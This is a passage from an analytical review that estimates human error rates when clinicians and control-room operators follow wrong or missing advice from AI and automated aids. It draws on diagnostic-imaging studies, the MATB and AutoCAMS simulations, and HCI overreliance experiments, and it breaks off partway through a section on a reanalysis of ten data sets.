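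Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, also found an error rate of one half, this time from a direct count. Their 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short cases, 11 of which had a wrong AI recommendation. They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations. If each participant's answers are as strongly correlated with one another as those of Skitka's students (0.24), the interval for the error rate is 0.43 to 0.57.

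The participants had reason to be suspicious, because they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right and lost points for accepting a wrong one. The first wrong recommendation came after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it, a rate of 0.41 with an interval of 0.30 to 0.53. Participants accepted the first wrong recommendation no more often than later ones, although that comparison depends on just two cases, one for each half of the sample.

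Half the participants had 45 seconds per case and half had no time limit, but the two groups accepted almost the same number of wrong recommendations, 189 and 185. The researchers counted 24 wrong recommendations that participants left unanswered as rejections. Excluding these raises the overall acceptance rate only to 0.52.

A bigger problem is that the study had no unaided group. Nurses don't usually make diagnoses, and it is unclear how many could have recognized the errors. If some couldn't, some of the 374 acceptances shouldn't count toward a commission rate. The trust ratings can't show how many nurses could recognize the errors. Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

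### Specialists who seldom change their minds

Dermatologists were much harder to influence. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 of them to judge 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about five. When their first answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong, the dermatologists switched to the wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases, a rate of 0.14 (interval 0.12 to 0.17).

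Their total error rate was nevertheless higher than in the nurse-dominated study:

| Cases with wrong advice | Number | Share of 1,115 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the advice | 546 | 0.49 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 82 | 0.07 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 3 | 0.003 |
| Wrong at the end | 625 | 0.56 |

The excess error is only 0.07, but the figure for the event tree is still 0.56. (The dermatologists' reluctance to change an answer also led to override errors, since they stuck with 1,245 of the 1,384 wrong answers that correct advice could have fixed.)

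The 0.56 is somewhat too high for most purposes because of how answers were scored. Dermatologists answered on a slider from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and anything from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 on a malignant lesion would therefore be counted as switching to a wrong answer, despite still leaning towards cancer. An analyst modelling the risk of missed melanomas would want a threshold that matches a real decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

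Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found similarly small effects among radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. The 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities in arm and hand X-rays. The AI they were given was wrong about 9 of the 21 examinations. They judged each image first, then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had used, and then its verdict.

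After a wrong verdict, the students erred in 27 of 53 decisions (0.51, interval 0.38 to 0.64) and the qualified radiographers in 17 of 39 (0.44, interval 0.29 to 0.59). Before any feedback, their error rates on these examinations had been 0.45 and 0.39. The increase was about 0.06 for students and 0.04 for radiographers, but this comparison is rough because the early answers were about single images and the final ones about whole examinations of two or more images. When Rainey and colleagues averaged accuracy by examination instead, it fell by 9.6 points for students and 4.3 for radiographers.

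Analysts using this study should take the counts from the separate rows for students and radiographers. The combined row lists 225 unaided decisions on these examinations, but the two groups made 146 and 109, a total of 255.

Before they saw any feedback, the students were right about only 49.9% of all images, no better than guessing, so their errors can't accurately be called commission errors. Viewing conditions were also poor, since 43% of participants used a phone. Students reported changing their minds after 32.7% of the AI's outputs and radiographers after 19.3%, but these figures include both helpful and harmful changes, so they can't serve as human error probabilities.

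### Mammograms and the missing baseline

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher error rates. In that study, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The intervals below come from the spread of scores within each group.

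| Radiologists | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Error, AI wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.80 | 0.71–0.90 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.55 | 0.43–0.66 |

The higher figures in the first two columns of percentages come from mammograms for which the AI suggested the correct grade. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) likewise describes performance as depending on whether the AI's prediction was correct. Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so the study has no unaided baseline, and the differences of 60 (for inexperienced radiologists), 57 and 37 percentage points between the columns do not measure the excess errors caused by wrong advice.

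Such a subtraction overstates the dermatologists' excess error. Their final answers were wrong in 29.5% of cases when the AI was right and 56.1% when it was wrong, a difference of 26.5 points, but their true excess error was 7.1 points. Correct advice had removed some errors from the first group of cases, but the overstatement arises mainly because the second group was harder. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were wrong on about 33% of the first group and 49% of the second, even though Küper and colleagues had picked the cases for wrong advice at random. With only five such images, a few hard ones are enough to create a gap of that size.

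The baseline for the mammograms could be anywhere below the observed error. If very experienced radiologists misgraded 40% of those 12 mammograms on their own, their excess error would be about 15 percentage points instead of 37. The total error rates of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55 can still be used in an event tree if the failure event is "radiologist assigns the wrong grade". Many wrong grades are harmless. For instance, BI-RADS 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy, so confusing them may make little difference to the patient.

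*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) has the baseline that the mammogram study lacks. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms. Here an error means that the reader rated such a scan as anything other than unremarkable:

| Readers | Error without AI | Error with false alarm | 95% interval with false alarm | Excess |
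|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 of 30 (0.37) | 23 of 30 (0.77) | 0.59–0.89 | 0.40 |
| Moderately experienced | 12 of 30 (0.40) | 16 of 30 (0.53) | 0.36–0.70 | 0.13 |
| Very experienced | 11 of 30 (0.37) | 11 of 30 (0.37) | 0.21–0.54 | 0 |

All three groups were about equally good at clearing these scans on their own, which makes the difference in how they responded to the AI more striking. But each level had only three readers, so one unusually cautious reader could have produced much of that difference. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat every reading as independent. The definition of an error is strict, since a slight suspicion doesn't necessarily lead to a further scan.

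### Electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and skin lesions

*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) is one of the best-designed studies. In it, 30 hospital residents read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with and without the machine's printed interpretation. When that interpretation was wrong, the residents agreed with it 67.7% of the time when they could see it (interval 57.2 to 76.7) and 34.6% when they couldn't (23.8 to 47.3).

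Residents independently made the same mistake as the machine in 34.6% of cases. Seeing the incorrect printout raised that rate by 33.1 percentage points, so the printout misled residents in about half of the cases in which they would otherwise have avoided the machine's mistake (0.331 / 0.654 = 0.51).

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, found a smaller effect in a much larger sample. They showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients who had trouble breathing. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as by predicting pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. With a biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points (interval 7.2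 to 15.5), which makes the error rate about 0.38.

Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining the model's output. For a biased model, the heatmap could highlight parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, which should have been a warning. Accuracy in this group still fell by 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2), and the difference from the group without heatmaps could easily be chance. An analyst therefore shouldn't lower an HEP just because the aid provides explanations. The averages may also understate the effect of wrong advice, since a model biased about pneumonia could still be right about heart failure.

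In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases, two of them with wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians followed the wrong advice both times.

These percentages count people, but they also limit the possible error rate per case. For radiologists, the rate is 0.28 if all the remaining radiologists rejected the advice both times, and 0.28 + 0.72 / 2 = 0.64 if they all followed it once. For the other physicians, the same calculation gives a range of 0.42 to 0.71. The percentages also show that errors cluster in particular people. If every radiologist had followed each piece of wrong advice with the same probability, 28% following both would imply a rate of √0.28, or 0.53 per case.

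General practitioners (GPs) had the highest error rate. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) describes an online survey in which 50 GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. When its diagnosis was wrong, only 10% of them correctly disagreed. Treating this as 45 errors in 50 decisions gives a rate of 0.90 (interval 0.80 to 0.96), compared with 0.56 for the dermatologists on a similar task. GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting the wrong diagnoses, which suggests that knowledge of the subject explains part of the gap. The images and scoring also differed, so the 34-point gap can't all be attributed to specialist training.

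Training level also made a large difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of 20 radiology residents who read written breast-imaging cases. Senior residents had much lower odds of error than junior residents (odds ratio 0.09). If junior residents erred in 80% of cases, for example, this ratio would mean an error rate of about 26% for senior residents. With so few participants, the ratio is too uncertain to use as a multiplier.

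### Missing alerts and unmarked cancers

Far fewer clinical experiments measure omission errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in simulated cases, using software meant to warn of dangerous prescriptions. When the software failed to warn them, the students' omission error rate was about 33 percentage points higher than with no warning software. False warnings raised the commission error rate by about 66 points.

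Both figures include only the errors the software added, so the probabilities for an event tree have to be higher. If students with no software overlooked 40% of the dangerous prescriptions, their omission rate with silent software would be about 0.73. Omission errors could be the more common kind in that study, even though the software added fewer of them, because students working without it already missed many dangerous prescriptions but seldom invented problems.

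Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, studied cancers that a detection aid had left unmarked. Twenty readers saw 60 sets of mammograms with the aid's marks, and 19 others saw the same mammograms without them. Readers with the aid recognized 21% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recognized 46%. The omission rate with the aid is therefore 0.79, which is 0.25 above the baseline of 0.54.

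About two-thirds of that omission rate comes from the difficulty of the cases, whereas nearly all of the omission rate in Skitka's flight simulation came from the aid. An analyst who added the excess from one setting to the baseline of the other would get a plausible-looking but poorly supported estimate.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a more recent eye-tracking experiment in which median sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader detects, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer. Readers were also less likely to look directly at the cancer, and looked for a shorter time when they did. The omission rate is 0.61 (1 − 0.39). The excess is 0.32 only if the 71% comes from the same cancers read without AI. If it comes from cancers that the AI had flagged, the subtraction has the same defect as in the BI-RADS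 study.

Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts this reduction in looking. The reduction means that at least some omissions are failures of detection, because a stricter criterion for responding would not by itself change how clinicians search.

### The clinical ranges

The rates below are conditional on the aid having failed.

| Study | Error | Rate | 95% interval | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
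| AI-trained physicians | Commission | 0.38, inferred | At least 0.27–0.50 | None |
| Choudhury and colleagues: nurses and physicians | Commission | 0.50 | 0.43–0.57 | None |
| Küper and colleagues: dermatologists | Commission | 0.56 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.49 |
| Rainey and colleagues: qualified radiographers | Commission | 0.44 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.39 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: radiologists | Commission | 0.55–0.80, by experience | 0.43–0.90 | None |
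| Aneurysm study | Commission | 0.37–0.77, by experience | 0.21–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |
| Tsai and colleagues: residents | Commission | 0.68 | 0.57–0.77 | 0.35 |
| Jabbour and colleagues: hospital clinicians | Commission | 0.38 | Not given | 0.27 |
| GPs and skin lesions | Commission | 0.90 | 0.80–0.96 | None |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004): mammogram readers | Omission | 0.79 | No count | 0.54 |
| AuntMinnie: mammogram readers | Omission | 0.61 | No count | Uncertain |
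| Lyell and colleagues: medical students | Omission | At least 0.33 | No count | Not given |

Most commission error rates lie between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower rates come from experienced readers or from cases that people handle fairly well alone, and the higher rates come from people working outside their specialty or early in their training. There is much less evidence on omission errors. A range of 0.6 to 0.8 is reasonable for cancers that an aid leaves unmarked, but it shouldn't be applied to a missing drug alert, where the relevant information may be plainly visible in the patient's record.

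The dermatologists' interval is the narrowest in the table, but it rests on only five images.

### Why some reviews report 6% to 11%

Readers who know the medical literature may find these rates implausibly high. A systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), also called *Automation bias*, found that advice turned a right decision into a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Later papers often repeat that range as the frequency of automation bias.

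The range is so much lower because, like the lowest figure in the weld example, it divides harmful switches by *all* consultations, including those with correct advice. The dermatologists' 82 harmful switches produce very different percentages depending on what they are divided by:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches, all consultations | 82 / 5,352 | 1.5% |
| Harmful switches, wrong advice only | 82 / 1,115 | 7.4% |
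| Harmful switches, wrong advice after a correct first answer | 82 / 569 | 14.4% |
| All final errors after wrong advice | 625 / 1,115 | 56.1% |

These dermatologists scored 1.5% on the reviewers' measure, better than the 6% to 11% for clinicians in the earlier studies, but their conditional error rate was still 0.56.

The conversion also works in the other direction if a paper states how often the advice was wrong. Suppose harmful switches occurred in 8% of all consultations and the aid was wrong in 30%. Then 0.08 / 0.30, or 27%, of the consultations with wrong advice ended in a harmful switch. If the clinicians were already wrong in another 40% of the consultations with wrong advice, and the advice corrected none of those errors, the total error rate with wrong advice is 67%, well inside the range from the individual experiments.

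### Evidence from deployed systems

Almost all of these rates come from written cases or test sets, and there is very little field data on what clinicians do when a deployed aid fails. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used short-term measures of task performance, and few looked at outcomes for patients or health systems.

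The large trials in real clinics measure overall accuracy with AI support, not how often clinicians err when the AI's advice is wrong or missing. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. With AI, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and sensitivity was 80.5% instead of 73.8%. This is good evidence that the AI helped overall, but the 19.5% miss rate with AI combines override errors and omission errors. If the AI failed to flag 20% of cancers (an invented figure), the radiologists could have missed none of those or nearly all of them and still missed 19.5% of cancers overall.

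Other field studies provide only part of the data the calculation needs. A sepsis model already in use at hospitals scored 0.63 in an independent test, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the model failed often, but the score does not measure how often clinicians noticed. After AI became routine in colonoscopy, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the AI may not be the cause. If it is, a hospital that measures its unaided error rate after introducing AI will get a baseline that is too high and will underestimate the excess error.

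Breast screening programs could estimate an omission rate from records they already keep. They would need the AI's output for every woman and a review of whether each cancer that appeared between screenings had been visible on the original mammogram. Suppose the AI left 40 visible cancers unflagged, of which radiologists caught 14 at screening and 26 came to light later. The omission rate would be 26 / 40 = 0.65, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.78. This estimate would be slightly too low because some missed cancers grow so slowly that nobody has found them yet.

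## Missed failures when monitoring process-control and multitask automation

Participants in most of the clinical experiments were given a case and only had to judge it, but a control-room operator may first have to notice that something is wrong, often while doing another job. Much of the laboratory evidence on how well people do this comes from two computer simulations, one of a cockpit and one of a life-support plant.

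### The two simulations

The cockpit simulation, NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, puts three jobs on one screen. The participant uses a joystick to keep a moving target centered, pumps fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watches four gauges for readings that drift out of range. In a typical experiment, an automated aid monitors the gauges while the participant does the other two jobs by hand. Researchers calculate the omission rate from the out-of-range readings that neither the aid nor the participant detects.

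*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used AutoCAMS, a life-support simulation of a space capsule's air supply, with five subsystems that normally run by themselves. When something breaks, a master alarm comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. The participant then has to order the right repair. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

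The errors people make in AutoCAMS are mostly commission errors, because the alarm has already alerted them to the fault. They can also make omission errors if the researchers make the alarm fail.

### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments with the cockpit tasks. The aid's reliability either stayed constant or alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose aid had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose aid alternated.

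*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri et al., 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be one of the same experiments, so an analyst shouldn't count its 24 participants twice. In each ten-minute block, 16 gauge readings drifted out of range. When the aid caught a fault, a red light came on and the aid corrected it. When the aid missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press a key. Constant aids caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16, while variable aids switched between 14 and 9.

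The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. With variable reliability, detection rose above 80% after the fourth block, which puts the omission rate below 0.20. With constant reliability, detection stayed low. The 1992 report shows the constant-reliability group's detection rate only as a curve, so an analyst must estimate the HEP from the graph.

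It made no significant difference whether an aid with constant reliability caught 14 faults or 9. This is surprising because people whose aid missed seven faults every ten minutes had plenty of evidence that it was unreliable. Parasuraman and his colleagues suggest that when automation's reliability never changes, people form an opinion of it early and then stop revising that opinion.

The instructions probably also raised the omission rate. Participants were told to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to catch whatever the aid missed. Everyone received the same instructions, so they don't explain the difference between the groups, but they do affect the absolute rate, which a risk model needs. An operator whose main duty is to watch the gauges would presumably miss fewer faults.

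An analyst who obtains the raw data should also average each participant's results before averaging across the constant group. Over the ten blocks with the aid working, some participants faced 20 silent failures and others faced 70, so a pooled count would mostly reflect the results of those with the worse aid.

### Why competing tasks matter

When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the tracking and fuel tasks, participants detected failures very efficiently, so they could evidently see the faults when monitoring was their only task. It also no longer mattered whether the aid's reliability varied.

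A simple calculation shows how other tasks can cause misses even when every look is perfect. Suppose a fault lasts ten seconds and the operator looks at the gauge at regular intervals. Someone who looks every eight seconds will see every fault. Someone who looks every 25 seconds will see only 10 / 25, or 40%, and miss the other 60%. An operator can also look and fail to register the problem, so the full omission rate is:

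P(miss) = P(no look in time) + P(look in time) × P(fault not taken in | look in time)

If the operator looks in time for 40% of faults but fails to notice a quarter of those, the omission rate is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. If a fault lasted a minute, the operator would have time to look at least twice, and the first term would fall to zero. The second term might fall much less, because someone who has glanced at a reading once and missed the fault may well miss it again.

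Because of the ten-second limit, the omission rate from the cockpit simulation is probably too high for a plant where faults persist for several minutes. For faults that last only seconds, the rate already includes the chance of running out of time.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports on 96 participants who monitored several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected fewer failures when workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which is plausible because a false alarm draws attention to the display. The ratio isn't enough to determine an HEP, because rates of 0.10 and 0.25 would fit it as well as 0.30 and 0.75.

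Participants in that study divided their gaze fairly evenly among the displays, and their detection rate hardly changed with the aid's reliability. An analyst can't assume that operators will watch an aid more closely just because it is less reliable.

The draft data collection by Xing and colleagues has a separate table of multipliers for multitasking, interruptions and distractions. Participants in the cockpit experiments were already doing three tasks at once, so an analyst should apply these multipliers to the error rate from those experiments only if the workplace is busier than the experiments were.

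### When the life-support alarm fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether engineering students would notice a fault when the AutoCAMS alarm failed. All 23 students in the analysis knew that the aid could fail, but only some had experienced silent failures in training. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alert for the tenth. Among students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures.

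These students were still checking readings. In the two minutes before earlier faults, the group that had only been warned opened about 14 readings a minute, and the other group opened about 19. But students who caught the first silent failure did not open readings at a significantly different rate from those who missed it. This rate is a crude measure, because a student can open many readings without opening the one that has changed. With so few participants, a real difference also might not have reached statistical significance.

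The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Experience of silent failures did not reduce this rate, and students who made the commission error had not made more omission errors than the others. A shared workload may still increase both errors together, but there was no sign in this small experiment that the same people are prone to both.

### How many followed a wrong diagnosis

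Manzey and colleagues measured checking more precisely. For each fault, they worked out which readings a person would need in order to confirm or reject the diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings and harder ones required three or four. The most difficult required two readings and two adjustments to the system to see how it responded. The computer recorded which of these steps each participant completed before ordering a repair.

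In their first experiment, 42 engineering students diagnosed faults with an aid and 14 without one. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The students had passed a test on the system, and the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis. Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, only one misdiagnosed the same fault.

The total error is 0.43 and the unaided baseline is 0.07, so the excess error is 0.36, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Most of the total error therefore comes from the aid, whereas in the dermatology experiment nearly all of the error preceded the advice. This error did not differ significantly among three versions of the aid that did different amounts of the work.

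In the second experiment, 88 students used the most automated version. Half of them received their first wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and 9 of those 44 followed it. The other 44 had already received one at the start, and 2 of them followed the next one. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the same 88 students, so its results do not come from a separate experiment.

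The rates for a first wrong diagnosis, 0.43 and 0.20, differ considerably even though both experiments came from one laboratory. Practice may be one reason, since students in the second experiment had to pass a 45-minute trial of diagnosing faults by hand, whereas the first used a written test. Some of the gap could also be chance. Reichenbach and colleagues give a range of 20% to 75% for earlier experiments with the same simulation, so the rate is very uncertain even when the task and participants match closely.

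### Not looking and not taking in

Some students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis without opening all the readings they needed. Others followed it after opening all of them, even though the readings plainly contradicted it.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Incomplete check | Opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |
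| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | About 80% of errors | About 20% of errors |

In the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 16 of the 29 errors came after a complete check. A supervisor who looked only at the computer log would have concluded that these students had verified the diagnosis properly.

In the first experiment, students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted it spent about as long as usual. This suggests that haste caused the errors but doesn't prove it, since noticing that a reading contradicts the diagnosis is a reason to look longer.

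The researchers stopped the second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the five students who followed the wrong advice after a complete check, four could not report the readings correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had actually been much lower. The fifth student knew about all the contradictory evidence but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

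Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Their evidence for it is good, but it comes from very few people, who may have misremembered what they saw. The pilots in the false engine-fire experiment also "remembered" signs that had never appeared. A student might have noticed the low flow, accepted the diagnosis anyway and then recalled a value that matched it. The questionnaire can't fully distinguish that from a failure to take in the reading.

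The distinction matters for any safeguard that makes people open the evidence. In the first experiment, at most 35 of the aided students made a complete check (11 who erred and up to 24 who didn't), so the error rate after a complete check was at least 11 / 35, or 0.31. If a new procedure had made everyone open every reading, and the 0.31 rate had applied to all of them, the overall error rate would have dropped only from 0.43 to 0.31. Assuming that a mandatory check would catch nearly every wrong diagnosis would therefore be much too optimistic.

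The split between the two causes varies too much to use as a constant. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, incomplete checks preceded about four in five commission errors. Students who made the error had opened 49% of the relevant readings during the nine earlier faults, compared with 89% for the other students. A mandatory check might have helped considerably more in that experiment.

### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

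Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't by itself show complacency. Nobody can watch several displays at once, and even the optimal schedule for checking them leaves gaps in which a short failure can begin and end unnoticed. In their view, people are complacent only if they check a display less often than the optimal schedule requires.

Suppose an aid fails to detect one fault an hour and each fault lasts ten seconds. An operator who wants to be certain of seeing it has to look every ten seconds, or 360 times for one fault. If each look takes a second, monitoring takes a tenth of the operator's time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with neglecting the other work, so the best schedule could easily have an omission rate well above zero.

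The cockpit experiments are open to this objection because they measured detection rather than where people looked. But the group with variable reliability caught more faults without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. This partly answers the objection, because it suggests that the other group could have looked more often without doing worse at those manual tasks. That inference depends on whether the tests could detect a small loss in manual performance.

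*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each schedule for dividing attention and applies the calculation to earlier data. In this model, the best schedule is the same whatever the aid's reliability. People with a constant, highly reliable aid followed a schedule with a higher penalty than the others did, which supports the claim that they monitored poorly. But their schedule became more efficient over time, which casts doubt on complacency as the reason, because growing complacency should have made it worse.

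The life-support experiments can address Moray and Inagaki's argument more directly, because they compare what people opened with what they needed to open, whether or not the aid was wrong. On average, aided students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment completed 93.5% of the necessary steps while the aid was still right. Over time they stopped opening readings that were merely useful but kept opening the essential ones, which looks more like efficiency than neglect.

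However, a complete check isn't necessarily optimal. The students completed 97.6% of the steps for simple faults and 91.1% for the most difficult, so they skipped more when checking took more effort. Someone weighing the effort of a check against a small chance of error would do the same. Students who skipped steps disobeyed an instruction, but that alone doesn't make their sampling irrational.

The objection does not apply to the 16 students who opened everything and still followed the aid. They had sampled enough by any standard, so the failure must have come after sampling.

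The dispute doesn't change the error rate in the risk model, but it matters when an organization tries to lower that rate. If operators already divide their attention about as well as they can, telling them to check more will take time from their other tasks. Keeping the critical readings always visible, or giving operators less to do at once, would be more promising.

### From students to control-room crews

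The intervals in the table treat each student as one independent trial. The omission rate is consistent with 8 misses among 10 students, and the 74% is consistent with 17 of 23.

| Study | Error | Rate | 95% interval | Rate without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Commission, first wrong diagnosis | 0.43 | 0.29–0.58 | 0.07 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Commission, first wrong diagnosis | 0.20 | 0.11–0.34 | No comparison group |
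| Bahner and colleagues | Commission, after two silent failures | 0.74 | 0.54–0.88 | No comparison group |
| Bahner and colleagues | Omission, first silent failure, warned only | 0.80 | 0.50–0.96 | No comparison group |

None of these rates comes from licensed operators. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who use such systems, and AutoCAMS requires knowledge of how the plant works. But the students learned it in a few hours, worked alone and had nothing at stake beyond the experiment. A control-room operator has years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may notice a mistake.

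Other differences between the laboratory and a real plant favor higher rates, so the reasons above may not justify lowering them. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that habits that take months or years to form in a real plant had only hours to form in the laboratory. An operator who has seen an aid give correct diagnoses for two years may check it less than a student who has seen 18 correct diagnoses. Colleagues may not help much, since pairs of students in Skitka's flight simulation missed about as many unannounced events as individuals did.

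Faults in a real plant can also be harder to diagnose than those in AutoCAMS, where a few readings were enough to identify the fault. This helps explain why unaided students did so well. Suppose that a plant's operators misdiagnose 20% of comparable faults on their own. In the first life-support experiment, the aid's wrong diagnosis led students to misdiagnose (0.43 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or about 39%, of the faults they would otherwise have got right. If it misled the operators at the same rate, their total error rate would be 0.20 + 0.39 × 0.80, or about 0.51, though experienced operators may resist wrong advice better than students do.

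The collection by Xing and colleagues includes data from nuclear operations and simulators, so an analyst could use it to check whether a proposed reduction for crews is reasonable. It has base error rates for problems with the availability and reliability of information, the category that would best fit a wrong diagnosis from an aid, and separate multipliers for training and for team factors. These figures can't replace a measurement of how often crews follow a faulty aid.

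A utility could make that measurement by inserting a wrong diagnosis into its regular simulator exercises. Each crew would count as one trial, since its members decide together. If 6 of 30 crews followed the diagnosis, the rate would be 0.20, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.37. That interval is no narrower than the one from the 44 students, but it would describe the people represented in the risk model. The simulator should also record which readings each crew opened, and the instructor should ask the crew what those readings showed before revealing that the aid was wrong.

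## Overreliance rates in human-computer interaction experiments

The life-support experiments were small because each student needed hours of training. Researchers in human-computer interaction use tasks that anyone can learn in minutes to study errors after wrong advice, so they can recruit hundreds of people online for a few dollars each.

### How the experiments measure overreliance

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a typical design. With advice from the language model GPT-5.1, 240 people who had some experience of buying used cars each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was wrong for exactly 4 of them. Participants earned a flat £2.50 for about 17 minutes' work.

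In human-computer interaction experiments, "overreliance" usually means the share of trials with wrong advice in which the person's final answer agrees with that advice. In one experiment, it was 56% for people who saw only the model's verdict and 65% for people who also saw explanations and separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications.

The measure counts all agreement, whatever the reason. With two possible answers, someone who ignores the advice and guesses at random will still agree with half of the wrong advice, so 56% is barely above chance. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't measure how much the advice contributed. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes with four possible exits partly to reduce this problem, because a random guess agrees with wrong advice only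 25% of the time.

When a task has more than two possible answers, the agreement rate also excludes some errors, because a person can reject the wrong advice and choose a different wrong answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment on meals in which some people saw the AI's advice with an explanation. When the advice was wrong, they agreed with it 64% of the time but gave a wrong answer 92% of the time. The analyst should use 0.92 if any wrong answer causes the harm, and 0.64 if only the AI's particular mistake does.

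### Excess error across ten data sets

The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues covers more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four of its ten data sets come from doctors. In the other six, members of the public judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews, looked for fake hotel reviews and manipulated videos, assessed news headlines, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. The acceptance rates of 34% for correct advice and about 20% for wrong advice are averages across all ten data sets.

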